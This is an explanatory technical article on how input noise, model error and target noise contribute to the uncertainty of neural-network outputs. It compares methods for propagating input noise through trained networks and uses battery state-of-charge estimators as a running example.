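# Model error and input noise in the uncertainty of neural-network outputs

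## What can make a neural network's output wrong?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. People then use the trained network on inputs whose answers they don't know. Its outputs are rarely exactly right, and uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to estimate numerically how wrong they may be.

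An electric car's charge gauge, for example, shows the battery's state of charge, which is the percentage of its capacity that remains. No instrument in the car measures this directly, so the car has to estimate it from voltage, current and temperature. *Lithium-Ion Battery State of Charge Estimation Using Deep Neural Network* (Singirikonda and Obulesu, 2023) describes a small network trained to do this for a lithium-ion cell. The network's five inputs are the latest voltage, current and temperature, plus the averages of voltage and current over the previous 500 seconds. On standard driving patterns, its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.14%, and its largest error was 6.65%.

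An error of 6.65% in a network's estimate of battery charge could have come from the sensors. In *Robust xEV Battery State-of-Charge Estimator Design Using a Feedforward Deep Neural Network*, Vidal, Kollmeyer and colleagues (2020) added errors of 4 millivolts, 110 milliamps and 5 °C to their training data because the sensors in electric vehicles on the market err by about that much. The error could also have come from the network, which only approximates the relationship between the readings and the battery's charge. Or the readings may not contain enough information to determine the charge. Two cells can show the same voltage, current and temperature but hold different amounts of charge because one is older or has just been used harder.

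### Splitting the error

Five symbols are enough to keep these causes apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the battery |
|---|---|---|
| z | true input | the cell's actual voltage, current and temperature |
| x | observed input: x = z + input noise | what the sensors report |
| f | true relationship | the average charge of cells whose true input is z |
| g | trained network | the estimator in the car |
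| y | target: y = f(z) + target noise | the charge of this particular cell |

The error of the network's output is y − g(x). Adding and subtracting f(z) and g(z) gives

y − g(x) = (y − f(z)) + (f(z) − g(z)) + (g(z) − g(x)).

Here y − f(z) is the target noise. Model error is g(z) − f(z), the gap between the network and the true relationship at the exact input z, so the term f(z) − g(z) is the model error with its sign reversed. The last term, g(z) − g(x), is the difference between the network's output at the true input z and its output at the input it received, x. The propagated uncertainty is the spread that this term alone produces when the network is held fixed.

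Suppose the cell holds 61.0% of its charge, while cells in its condition hold 60.0% on average. The network would output 58.5% given perfect readings, but outputs 59.7% given the actual ones. The target noise is 1.0 point, the model error is −1.5 points, and sensor error raises the output by 1.2 points. The total error is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3 points. Perfect sensors would have made this estimate worse, with an error of 2.5 points, because the sensor error happened to cancel most of the model error. Better sensors help on average, and a statement of uncertainty can only describe averages over many cases.

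The equation is exact for noise of any size. One could also compare f and g at x and pass the input noise through f. The version above is more convenient because anyone with the network can evaluate g at as many inputs as they like, but they cannot evaluate f.

### Describing the spread

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the quantity itself, such as millivolts or percentage points. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and zero when there is no straight-line trend between them. In the battery network, a voltage sensor that reads 4 millivolts high raises both the latest voltage and the 500-second average by 4 millivolts. Across a fleet of sensors with differing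 offsets, the errors in those two inputs therefore have a positive covariance, and treating them as unrelated would misjudge their joint effect.

How far an input error moves the output depends on the slope of the network. If the estimated charge rises by 0.3 points for each extra millivolt, a 4-millivolt error moves it by 1.2 points. A network with several inputs and outputs has one such slope for each pairing, and the Jacobian, J, is the matrix that holds them all, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For small noise,

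g(x) − g(z) ≈ J (x − z).

The slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs vary, so noise from the same sensor can cause substantial error at one state of charge and almost none at another.

A 95% interval is a range built to contain the true value in 95% of cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around zero, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a 95% interval. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval, so a 95% interval that contains the true value 80% of the time has 80% coverage and is too narrow. Coverage is an average over cases, so a gauge can have 95% coverage over a year of driving and much lower coverage on freezing mornings.

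The proviso "around zero" matters because "noise" suggests errors that cancel out over many readings, and some errors don't. *Effect of State of Charge Uncertainty on Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2022) models the voltage sensor's error as averaging zero but gives the current sensor's error a mean equal to the sensor's drift. An engineer who doesn't know the drift, and so can't subtract it, will centre the interval in the wrong place even if the standard deviation is correct.

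When the parts of the error average zero and have no covariance with one another, their variances add. This gives a rough way to separate the errors reported in *Dual-phase optimized deep learning framework for accurate, efficient, and robust battery SoC* (Sasikala and Mani, 2025), which tested a larger battery network with increasing noise on its inputs. The root-mean-square error was 2.32% with no added noise and 2.98% at the highest level. Squared, these are 5.4 and 8.9, so about 60% of the squared error in the noisiest test was there before anyone added noise. The 2.32% includes more than model error. The original recordings presumably already held some sensor noise, and for one of the two datasets the "true" charge came from adding up measured current over time, a method whose errors accumulate. Someone who assumed the network was perfect and carried only the added noise through it would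 estimate an error of about 1.9%, when the actual error was close to 3%.

### What makes each part smaller

A better sensor reduces the error from input noise, g(z) − g(x). It doesn't change the target noise, or the model error of a network that is already trained.

More data or better training can reduce some model error, but not all of it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, trace model error to several causes with different remedies. One is that training starts from random weights and can end with different final weights. Singirikonda and Obulesu trained each size of network 100 times and found that the error varied by about a factor of two from run to run. Disagreement among such retrained copies is also a common measure of model error. More careful training reduces this variation. Another cause is the particular set of examples the network learned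 from, and training on more examples reduces its effect.

More data does not remove misspecification, which occurs when no setting of the weights reproduces the true relationship. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, unlimited data leads to the best straight line, but the remaining gap stays until somebody changes the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) argues that misspecification still matters for neural networks, even though large enough ones can approximate almost any function. According to the paper, dismissing misspecification for that reason assumes a complete set of relevant inputs, measured without error.

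Noise in the training inputs can cause model error. Suppose f is a straight line with slope b, the true inputs are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation λ, and the sensor adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. Given a reading x, the best guess of the true input is x / (1 + σ²/λ²), a formula that appears in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021). The guess is closer to zero than the reading because an extreme reading tends to be partly due to noise. A network trained on noisy readings therefore learns the slope b / (1 + σ²/λ²). If σ is half of λ, the learned slope is 0.8b, which is 20% too shallow however many readings the training set contains. The shallower line is the best rule for predicting y from equally noisy readings, but it doesn't match f, so its predictions will be systematically wrong if a better sensor is connected later.

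More data also fails to help when it comes from the wrong inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. The input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin is flipped once before any data are collected. At input 0, each label is a new coin toss, independent of the hidden coin. At input 1, the label is always the hidden coin's result. If all the training data are at input 0, even a million examples give no information about the label at input 1, though a single observation there would reveal it. If a small fraction of the data comes from input 1, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. A battery network trained only in a warm laboratory and then used in winter has a milder version of this problem, because cold cells share at least some physics with warm ones.

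Target noise can be lowered only by giving the network different inputs, which changes f. A better sensor or more training doesn't reduce it. The averages in the battery network carry information about the last few minutes of driving, so the network can predict variation that would otherwise count as target noise. Gruber and colleagues show that leaving out such a variable raises the variance of y on average. But the noise may also differ from one value of the missing variable to another, and then a single figure for all cases is too large for some and too small for others. If old cells vary more than new ones and the network has no input for age, its intervals could be too wide for new cells and too narrow for old ones.

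### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature sorts uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the true relationship. The usual view is that learning more reduces epistemic uncertainty and nothing reduces aleatoric uncertainty. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) follows this scheme and places noise in the inputs and noise in the targets together under the "not reducible" heading.

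The common mathematical definition of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty uses every setting of the weights that is plausible given the training data. The aleatoric part is the variance of y under one setting, averaged over all the settings. The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted mean across settings. The aleatoric part includes target noise and the epistemic part includes at least some of the model error, but there is no separate term for input noise.

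Gruber and colleagues show where it ends up. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of y given the observed input. Provided the reading x carries no information about y beyond what z carries, that variance splits as

Var(y | x) = average of Var(y | z) + variance of f(z),

where the average and the variance on the right run over all the true inputs z that could have produced the reading x. The average is ordinary target noise. The variance of f(z) exists only because the sensor is imperfect, and it counts as aleatoric: it is randomness in the data, and a million more readings from the same sensor would leave it where it is. Yet a better instrument reduces it. If each term contributes a standard deviation of 1 point, the total is 1.41 points, and a sensor with half the noise brings it down to about 1.12. An uncertainty that somebody can cut by a fifth with a purchase order is an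 odd thing to call irreducible.

Martin and Elster call input noise "aleatoric" but give it a separate term, because neither the target-noise variance nor the uncertainty about the weights accounts for it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning* (van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang, 2024) lists the sources of uncertainty one by one and drops the aleatoric–epistemic distinction, partly because geoscientists can rarely repeat an experiment to see what varies.

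Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on what one is allowed to change. A gambler can't predict a die roll, but a physicist with enough measurements of the throw could in principle. Haußmann and colleagues accept that in such cases the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the chosen model. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory leaves nothing further to measure. People also disagree about how to classify misspecification. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, one school calls it aleatoric because no data will remove it within the chosen family of models, while another rejects this because a better family would remove it. Young concludes more generally that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way of gathering data. Input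 noise, model error and target noise are safer terms because their definitions don't depend on what can be reduced.

### The noise-free value and the next observation

An interval can be for f(z), the value without target noise, or for y, a new observation that includes it. Martin and Elster write the variance for y as the variance for f(z) plus the target-noise variance, and they object to including the target-noise variance when someone wants to know f(z).

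Whether to predict y or f(z) depends on the source of the target noise. If the noise reflects real differences between cells, the driver needs y, because the car runs on the charge in this particular cell. If it comes from the laboratory meter that recorded the training answers, f(z) is the useful quantity, because there is no reason to predict the meter's noise.

The 95% interval for y can be much wider than the one for f(z). Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points for the uncertainty about f(z) and 2 points for the target noise. The variances add to 6.25, so the standard deviation for y is 2.5 points. The 95% interval is then about ±2.9 points for f(z) and about ±4.9 points for y.

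The choice also matters when someone tests the interval. Martin and Elster could check the coverage of f(z) because they generated some of their data from a known function. With real data we can observe only y, which is why Haußmann and colleagues concentrate on predictions of new observations. If the errors are normally distributed, anyone who checks the ±2.9-point interval against noisy observations will find a coverage of about 76% and may wrongly conclude that the interval for f(z) is faulty.

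## How is input noise carried through a trained network?

The propagated uncertainty is how much the output of a fixed network g would vary over the true inputs that could have produced a reading. The usual approach treats the unknown true input z as Gaussian around the reading x, with a covariance matrix S that describes the sensor noise, and then finds the mean and covariance of g(z). Centring the distribution on x ignores any knowledge of which inputs are common. Using that knowledge would shift the centre towards typical values.

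The entries of S come from repeated readings or from a datasheet. Laino's doctoral thesis, *Measurement Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, converts both to standard deviations using the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the international standard. If a datasheet gives a tolerance of ±4 millivolts and every error within it is equally likely, the standard deviation is 4/√3, or about 2.3 millivolts.

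Holding the network fixed leaves out any uncertainty that comes from training. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives two reasons for doing it anyway. A tester may have only black-box access to the network, and so be able to run it but not retrain it. Propagation through a fixed network is also useful for sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the output. For example, if most of the propagated variance in a charge gauge comes from the temperature sensor, a better voltmeter will hardly reduce it.

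### The linear rule

The oldest method replaces the network with its tangent at the reading. A small input error δ then moves the output by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, and the covariance of that shift is the average of (Jδ)(Jδ)ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Since the average of δδᵀ is S,

output covariance ≈ J S Jᵀ.

Suppose the estimated charge rises by 0.3 points per millivolt of the latest voltage and falls by 0.1 points per millivolt of the 500-second average. An unknown constant offset in the voltage sensor, with a standard deviation of 4 millivolts, shifts both inputs by the same amount. Their effects partly cancel, so the output's standard deviation is 4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.8 points. Leaving the covariance out of S would mean adding the variances from the two inputs, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.26 points.

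One can also apply the rule to each layer in turn, using that layer's Jacobian. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, point out that this gives the same result, because the chain rule makes J the product of the layers' Jacobians. Applying the rule to the whole network usually takes less computation. A layer of 1,000 units has a covariance matrix with a million entries, whereas computing J takes about as much computation as running the network once for each input or once for each output, whichever number is smaller. For a battery network with one output, that is about one extra run. Kalman-filter methods still go layer by layer because they can then add a term for model error at each step.

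The linear rule is exact if g is a straight line but can be badly wrong otherwise. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes sin(z), where the reading is 0 and the noise has variance σ². The slope at 0 is 1, so the linear rule gives an output variance of σ². The true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2, which never exceeds one half. When σ is 0.1, the two agree to within about 1%. When σ is 2, the linear rule gives a variance of 4, even though the output always lies between −1 and 1.

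The *Guide* has extra terms for strongly nonlinear functions, built from second and third derivatives. Laino considers them too complicated for a large network and uses a linear approximation instead. They also wouldn't help with many networks, because the most common building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Its second derivatives are zero on every piece and don't exist at the creases, so the extra terms can't account for the creases, where the linear approximation needs correcting.

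### One unit near its kink

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum W of the previous layer's outputs and returns X = max(W, 0). Suppose W is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Write W = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, with density φ and cumulative probability Φ. The unit is active when Z is above −μ/σ, which happens with probability Φ(μ/σ). Averaging W and W² over that range gives the exact mean and second moment:

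E[X] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

E[X²] = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ)

The variance is E[X²] − E[X]².

If σ = 1 and μ = −0.5, the unit's average input is half a standard deviation below the kink. The slope there is zero, so the linear rule gives an output of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, even though noise pushes the input above zero 31% of the time. When the average input is half a standard deviation above the kink, the linear rule overstates the uncertainty because it passes on all the noise, although the kink cuts off the lower part.

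| Method | Mean and standard deviation, μ = −0.5 | Mean and standard deviation, μ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| Exact formulas | 0.20 and 0.41 | 0.70 and 0.74 |

Linearization can be improved by using the average slope over the noise instead of the slope at a single point. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating uncertainty from feed-forward network based sensing using quasi-linear approximation*, take this method from control engineering and find it more accurate than ordinary linearization. The average slope of a ReLU is the probability that it is active. For μ = −0.5 that probability is 0.31, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. This is still too small, but much closer than the zero that ordinary linearization gives.

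Petersen and colleagues defend the linear rule by proving that, for a single ReLU, no other Gaussian shares more probability with the true output distribution. At μ = −0.5, the true output is exactly zero 69% of the time, and the linear rule's spike at zero captures all of that probability. But someone who wants an error bar also needs to know about the other 31%, when the output is positive.

A better defence of the linear rule is that a network has many units, and their errors can partly cancel because, as the table shows, they go in both directions. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, studied deep networks of leaky ReLUs, whose slope below zero is 0.01 instead of 0. They found that the linear rule stayed accurate even for large input noise, which they attribute to the tendency of errors at individual units to cancel as they pass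 through the network. Their test networks imitated mathematical operations on polynomials, and the rule may be less accurate for other networks.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling needs no slopes. One draws many possible true inputs from the distribution around x, runs each through the network and measures the spread of the outputs. One can draw inputs with covariance S by multiplying a matrix A that satisfies AAᵀ = S by a vector of independent standard normal numbers and adding x. The outputs give a mean and a variance, and sorting them gives an interval without assuming a particular shape for their distribution. The method works on a black-box network and with any noise that a computer can simulate.

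Sampling needs many runs to estimate the mean precisely, because the error in the estimate is typically the output's standard deviation divided by √N, where N is the number of samples. If the output's standard deviation is 1.2 points, a thousand samples give the mean to within about 0.04 points and a million to within about 0.001. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. A thousand samples are enough for most error bars, since they give the standard deviation of a roughly normal output to within about 2%.

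Rare events require more samples. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about a hundred million samples, so that the event occurs about a hundred times.

*Analytical results for uncertainty propagation through trained machine learning regression models* (Thompson, 2024) compared sampling with exact formulas for several older kinds of model. For each model, sampling took more computation than the formula once the required accuracy passed a certain level. Formulas are also easier to reproduce, because another laboratory doesn't need a record of the random draws.

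### The unscented transform

The unscented transform replaces the random samples with a few chosen points. For m inputs it uses 2m + 1 of them: the reading x, and a pair on either side of it for each column aᵢ of the matrix A,

x ± √(m + κ) aᵢ.

The parameter κ controls how far the points lie from the centre. The centre has weight κ/(m + κ) and every other point has weight 1/(2(m + κ)). With these weights, the points have the same mean x and covariance S as the distribution they represent. One runs the network at each point and computes the weighted mean and covariance of the outputs.

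For the ReLU unit with μ = −0.5, setting κ to 2 puts the points at −2.23, −0.5 and 1.23. Only the last makes the unit active. The weighted outputs have mean 0.21 and standard deviation 0.46, against exact values of 0.20 and 0.41, which is a good approximation for three evaluations. The battery network with five inputs would need 11 runs, and a network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels would need 1,569. With that many inputs, ordinary sampling may take less computation.

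The unscented transform evaluates the network at only a few points, so it can miss how the output varies between them. Kuang and Lin construct a network that computes a sine wave crossing zero at all three points. The transform then gives an output with no variation, although the real output varies between −1 and 1.

### An exact answer for one hidden layer

Thompson and McCrory show that, for a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, one can compute the output's mean and variance without sampling or linear approximation. If the input is Gaussian, so is every weighted sum of inputs, and the formulas above then give the exact mean and variance of each hidden unit. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so its mean follows from their means, but its variance also depends on their covariances.

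That requires the average product of two units, E[XᵢXⱼ]. Let ρ be the correlation between the inputs of the two units (their covariance divided by both standard deviations), and write aᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ and ωᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − ρaⱼ)/√(1 − ρ²). If φ₂ and Φ₂ are the density and cumulative probability of a pair of standard normal variables with correlation ρ, then

E[XᵢXⱼ] = μⱼσᵢ φ(aᵢ) Φ(ωⱼᵢ) + μᵢσⱼ φ(aⱼ) Φ(ωᵢⱼ) + σᵢσⱼ(1 − ρ²) φ₂(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (μᵢμⱼ + ρσᵢσⱼ) Φ₂(aᵢ, aⱼ).

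When ρ is zero, this reduces to the product of the two means, as it should for independent units. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) had earlier expressed the same covariance as an infinite series, which users have to truncate.

Thompson and McCrory tested their formulas on lithium-ion cells. The network estimated state of health, a measure of how much a cell has aged, from two numbers that summarize the cell's electrical impedance. It had 12 hidden units and was trained on 124 examples. They computed the mean and variance of the output for each of 40 test cases, both with the formulas and by sampling. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the two calculations.

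| Samples | Difference in the mean | Difference in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00031 |
| 10,000 | 0.00065 | 0.00011 |
| 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.000033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000068 | 0.000010 |

A thousand times as many samples shrinks both differences about 30-fold, close to the √1,000 ≈ 32 one would expect if the formulas are exact and all the error is in the sampling. (The paper's text puts both differences below 0.00001 at a million samples, but its table doesn't bear this out for the mean.)

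### Deeper networks

The exact method works for only one hidden layer because the outputs of that layer aren't Gaussian. Each output has a spike of probability at zero and a tail above it, and the weighted sums that the second layer takes of these outputs aren't Gaussian either. A ReLU's mean output depends on the whole distribution of its input, including how much of it lies above zero, so the input's mean and variance are no longer enough to calculate it exactly.

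Moment matching carries on regardless. At each layer it computes the mean and covariance of the units, then replaces their true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. In the version by Wright and colleagues, a layer with weight matrix M and offsets b takes two steps:

1. Turn the incoming mean m and covariance C into Mm + b and MCMᵀ. This step is exact.
2. Treat the result as Gaussian and use the ReLU formulas to find the mean and covariance after the units. In general this is exact only in the first hidden layer.

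The usual justification for the normal approximation is that a sum of many variables tends towards a normal distribution, as long as they aren't too strongly related. Wide layers sum over many units, so the approximation is often reasonable.

Moment matching, which treats each unit's output as Gaussian, can still fail. Kuang and Lin describe a network whose first unit outputs either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The second unit switches on only if its input exceeds 3, so it always outputs zero. But the first unit's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. If the second unit would output 100 when on, moment matching gives its output a standard deviation of about 15, when the true value is zero.

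Moment matching is much more accurate on typical networks. Wright and colleagues compared it with 75,000 Monte Carlo samples on networks with random weights and four or eight layers. The sampled variance was on average 0.7% to 1.6% larger than the moment-matching variance, depending on the type of network. On a trained network that recognizes handwritten digits, the average gap was under 1% for all ten outputs. An older method that approximates the network itself gave variances that were much too small, with the sampled variances 38% to 73% larger.

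The advantage of moment matching over the linear rule depends on the noise and on how error is measured. Kuang and Lin prove that, for smooth units and small noise, halving the noise cuts the error of moment matching by a factor of 16 and that of the linear rule by only 4. They also tested both on 36 random networks designed to be difficult. With large input noise, the linear rule's median error was about 340 times that of moment matching, and the error of one version of the unscented transform was about 33 times that of moment matching. Petersen and colleagues, however, found the linear rule slightly better than an approximate form of moment matching on a small flower-classification network with four ReLU layers. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true distributions, whereas Kuang and Lin scored the mean and the covariance, which is more relevant to an error bar.

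For a layer of n units, moment matching takes on the order of n³ operations and one Monte Carlo sample takes n², so moment matching requires roughly as much computation as n samples. A popular shortcut keeps each unit's variance but drops the covariances, which reduces the computation to about two ordinary runs of the network. Dropping the covariances can cause large errors. If 100 units all copy the same noisy input and the next layer averages them, the average is as noisy as the input, but the shortcut treats the copies as independent and gives a standard deviation ten times too small. Moment matching also has no exact formulas yet for softmax, and so for the attention layers that use it, whereas sampling works on any layer.

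Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go beyond the mean and covariance by also carrying forward higher-order cumulants, which describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. On random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their estimates of the mean output were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The advantage was largest for rare events. These results are for wide networks with random weights, and training can introduce patterns in the weights that such methods don't account for.

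### Splitting the distribution

All of these shortcuts work better when the noise is small, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. A wide Gaussian is nearly the same as a weighted sum of narrower ones, called a Gaussian mixture, so one can split the input distribution into narrow components, carry each through the network with a simple rule and add up the results.

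The ReLU unit with μ = −0.5 and σ = 1 shows the effect. Its input can be split into three components, each with standard deviation 0.71. One is centred at −0.5 with weight 1/2, and the other two are at −1.5 and 0.5 with weight 1/4 each, which keeps the overall mean and variance the same. The linear rule sends the two lower components to zero and leaves the upper one unchanged. The combined output has a standard deviation of 0.41, which agrees with the exact value, though partly by luck, since the mean is 0.13 instead of 0.20. Without the split, the linear rule gave zero for both the mean and the standard deviation.

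Software can look up good splits in a precomputed table. *Higher-Order Tensor-Based Deferral of Gaussian Splitting for Orbit Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) describes such a library, in which every split preserves the original mean and variance. Choosing where to split is harder. Splitting each of five inputs three ways gives 243 components, and repeating this at a later layer quickly becomes unmanageable. *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) compares ways of choosing the direction and finds that the best ones select directions in which the input is uncertain and the function is also strongly curved.

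Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, apply the idea to trained networks. Their algorithm splits some mixture components to keep the approximation accurate and merges others to limit their number. It splits components based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. They don't assume that the output or any intermediate layer is Gaussian, and they prove that their estimate converges to the true output distribution. In their tests on a range of datasets and networks, the estimates were highly accurate and took a reasonable amount of computation compared with Monte Carlo sampling. A mixture can also show that an output has two separate likely values, which can't be seen from a mean and variance alone.

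*Piecewise Linear Transformation* gives another method for ReLU-type networks when the input noise isn't Gaussian. It can carry a distribution of any shape through the network's linear pieces, with proven bounds on the error.

### Error in the calculation and error in the network

Every comparison so far has been between two calculations on a fixed network. The table from Thompson and McCrory's battery test does not use the measured health of the 40 test cases. The formulas and the samples would still have converged if they had trained the network badly, or not at all.

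This is easy to forget when reporting the result. Carratù, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Input Data Measurement Uncertainty Propagation in Artificial Neural Networks*, carry input uncertainty through a network and present the outcome as the measurement uncertainty of the prediction, in line with the *Guide*. Thompson, who also works within the *Guide*'s framework, states that propagation through a fixed model is not a comprehensive evaluation and notes that the *Guide* calls for including model uncertainty. He allows one exception, when the quantity of interest is the model's own output. For example, if a regulator defined a battery score as the output of a particular published network, that network would have no model error for that score.

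Suppose the network in a charge gauge reads 1.5 points low for all cells in a certain condition, and sensor noise moves its output by a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A thousand samples would be enough to estimate that standard deviation to within about 0.03 points, and a million to within about 0.001. But every sample passes through the same network, so every output is shifted 1.5 points low, and the spread of the outputs doesn't reflect this error.

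## What does assuming a perfect network leave out?

Under the perfect-model assumption, g equals f, or is close enough that the difference doesn't matter. Comparing the average squared error of the output at a given reading with the propagated variance shows what this assumption leaves out.

### The expected squared error

A network g with one input and one output receives a reading x. The true input is z = x + δ, where δ has mean zero and standard deviation s. The target is y = f(x + δ) + ε, where the target noise ε has standard deviation t and mean zero for every value of z. The model error at the reading is b = g(x) − f(x).

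If the noise is small, f is nearly straight over the range of likely inputs, so f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′δ, where f′ is the slope of f at x. The error of the output is then

y − g(x) ≈ f′δ − b + ε.

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. At a given reading b is a fixed number, so its products with δ and ε average zero. The product of δ and ε also averages zero, because ε has no tendency to be positive or negative at any particular true input. That leaves

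average squared error ≈ f′²s² + b² + t².

The linear rule gives g′²s², where g′ is the slope of the network. It has no term for model error or target noise. It also multiplies the input noise by the network's slope, although the size of the actual error depends on the slope of f.

The result holds only if the true input is centred on the reading. If the sensor drifts, so that δ averages d instead of zero, b² becomes (f′d − b)². With a true slope of 2, a drift of 0.2 would cancel a model error of 0.4 or double it, depending on the signs.

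### A worked example

Suppose the true slope is 2, the network's slope is 1.5, s = 0.2, b = 0.4 and t = 0.1. The propagated standard deviation is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. The actual root-mean-square error is √((2 × 0.2)² + 0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.57, nearly twice as large.

Someone who trusts the propagated figure will report a 95% interval of ±0.59 around the output. But the output is 0.4 too high on average, and y varies around its own average with a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.01) = 0.41. If that variation is normal, the interval contains y about 67% of the time, and y falls below the interval in nearly all the other cases.

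This happens because the calculation omits b and t and uses the network's learned slope, which may be wrong. The table shows the effect of fixing only one of these two faults.

| What the error bar includes | Standard deviation | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise, with the network's slope | 0.30 | 67% |
| Input noise, with the true slope | 0.40 | 82% |
| Input noise with the network's slope, b and t | 0.51 | 93% |
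| Input noise with the true slope, b and t | 0.57 | 96% |

In this example the missing terms do more damage than the wrong slope. (The last row isn't exactly 95% because b shifts the errors to one side, so they don't follow a normal distribution around zero.)

Ordinary training compares only a network's outputs with the right answers, so its slopes can be wrong even when its outputs are accurate. Suppose f is a straight line with slope 2 and the network computes f(x) + 0.01 sin(100x). Its outputs are always within 0.01 of the right answer, but its slope varies between 1 and 3. With s = 0.2, the correct figure is 0.40, but the linear rule gives anything from 0.20 to 0.60, depending on the reading. Monte Carlo sampling gives 0.40 at every reading because its samples cover many ripples.

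Sampling has this advantage more generally. The standard deviation of g(z) differs from that of f(z) by at most the standard deviation of the model error over the same range of inputs. If the model error is small, or hardly changes within the range of the noise, sampling gets the contribution of input noise about right. In the worked example the model error changes with a slope of −0.5, so its standard deviation over the noise is 0.1, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.30 and 0.40. Training on noisy inputs can also make the learned slope too shallow, and sampling doesn't correct that.

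### Better sensors and flat regions

The propagated uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the input noise and reaches zero when the readings are exact, but the actual error levels off at √(b² + t²). The following results use the same values as the example for everything except the input noise.

| Input noise s | Propagated standard deviation | Actual root-mean-square error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
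|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.42 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0% |

Using a better sensor or averaging repeated readings makes the estimates more accurate but the intervals much less reliable. If the errors in 16 readings of the same input are independent, averaging them cuts s from 0.20 to 0.05. The error falls by about a quarter, but the intervals' coverage falls from 67% to 4%.

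The propagated uncertainty is also zero wherever the network is flat, however noisy the inputs are and however wrong the output is. A ReLU network is flat wherever every unit that could pass on a change in the input is off. Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, found this in networks that recognize handwritten digits. They point out that earlier propagation methods treat the network as a perfect model. When they made the same assumption, raising the input noise widened the error bars on some outputs but left others at exactly zero, because the ReLUs at those outputs were off. One badly trained network, with 56.1% accuracy, gave zero variance for some digits whatever image it received. Their added term for model error was also zero for those digits, because they computed it from the variation in the network's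 own values.

Sampling helps when the network is flat only at the reading, as with the ReLU unit just below its kink in the previous section. If the network is flat throughout the range of the noise, sampling also gives zero uncertainty, because every sample produces the same output.

### Does propagation always understate the error?

It doesn't. For small noise, the propagated variance is too small exactly when

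g′²s² < f′²s² + b² + t².

If the network is no steeper than the true relationship, the propagated uncertainty is too small whenever there is any model error or target noise. If the network is steeper, the extra slope can outweigh the missing terms and make the uncertainty too large. For example, if the network's slope in the example were 3 and its model error 0.1, the propagated standard deviation would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.60. The actual root-mean-square error would be √(0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.42, so the stated interval would be over 40% too wide.

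Propagation underestimates the same network's error when the sensor is accurate enough. The condition rearranges to (g′² − f′²)s² < b² + t², which here is 5s² < 0.02, or s below about 0.063. At s = 0.05, the propagated error is 0.15 and the actual error is 0.17. A team that finds its error bars too wide with a poor sensor can't assume they will still be wide enough with a better one.

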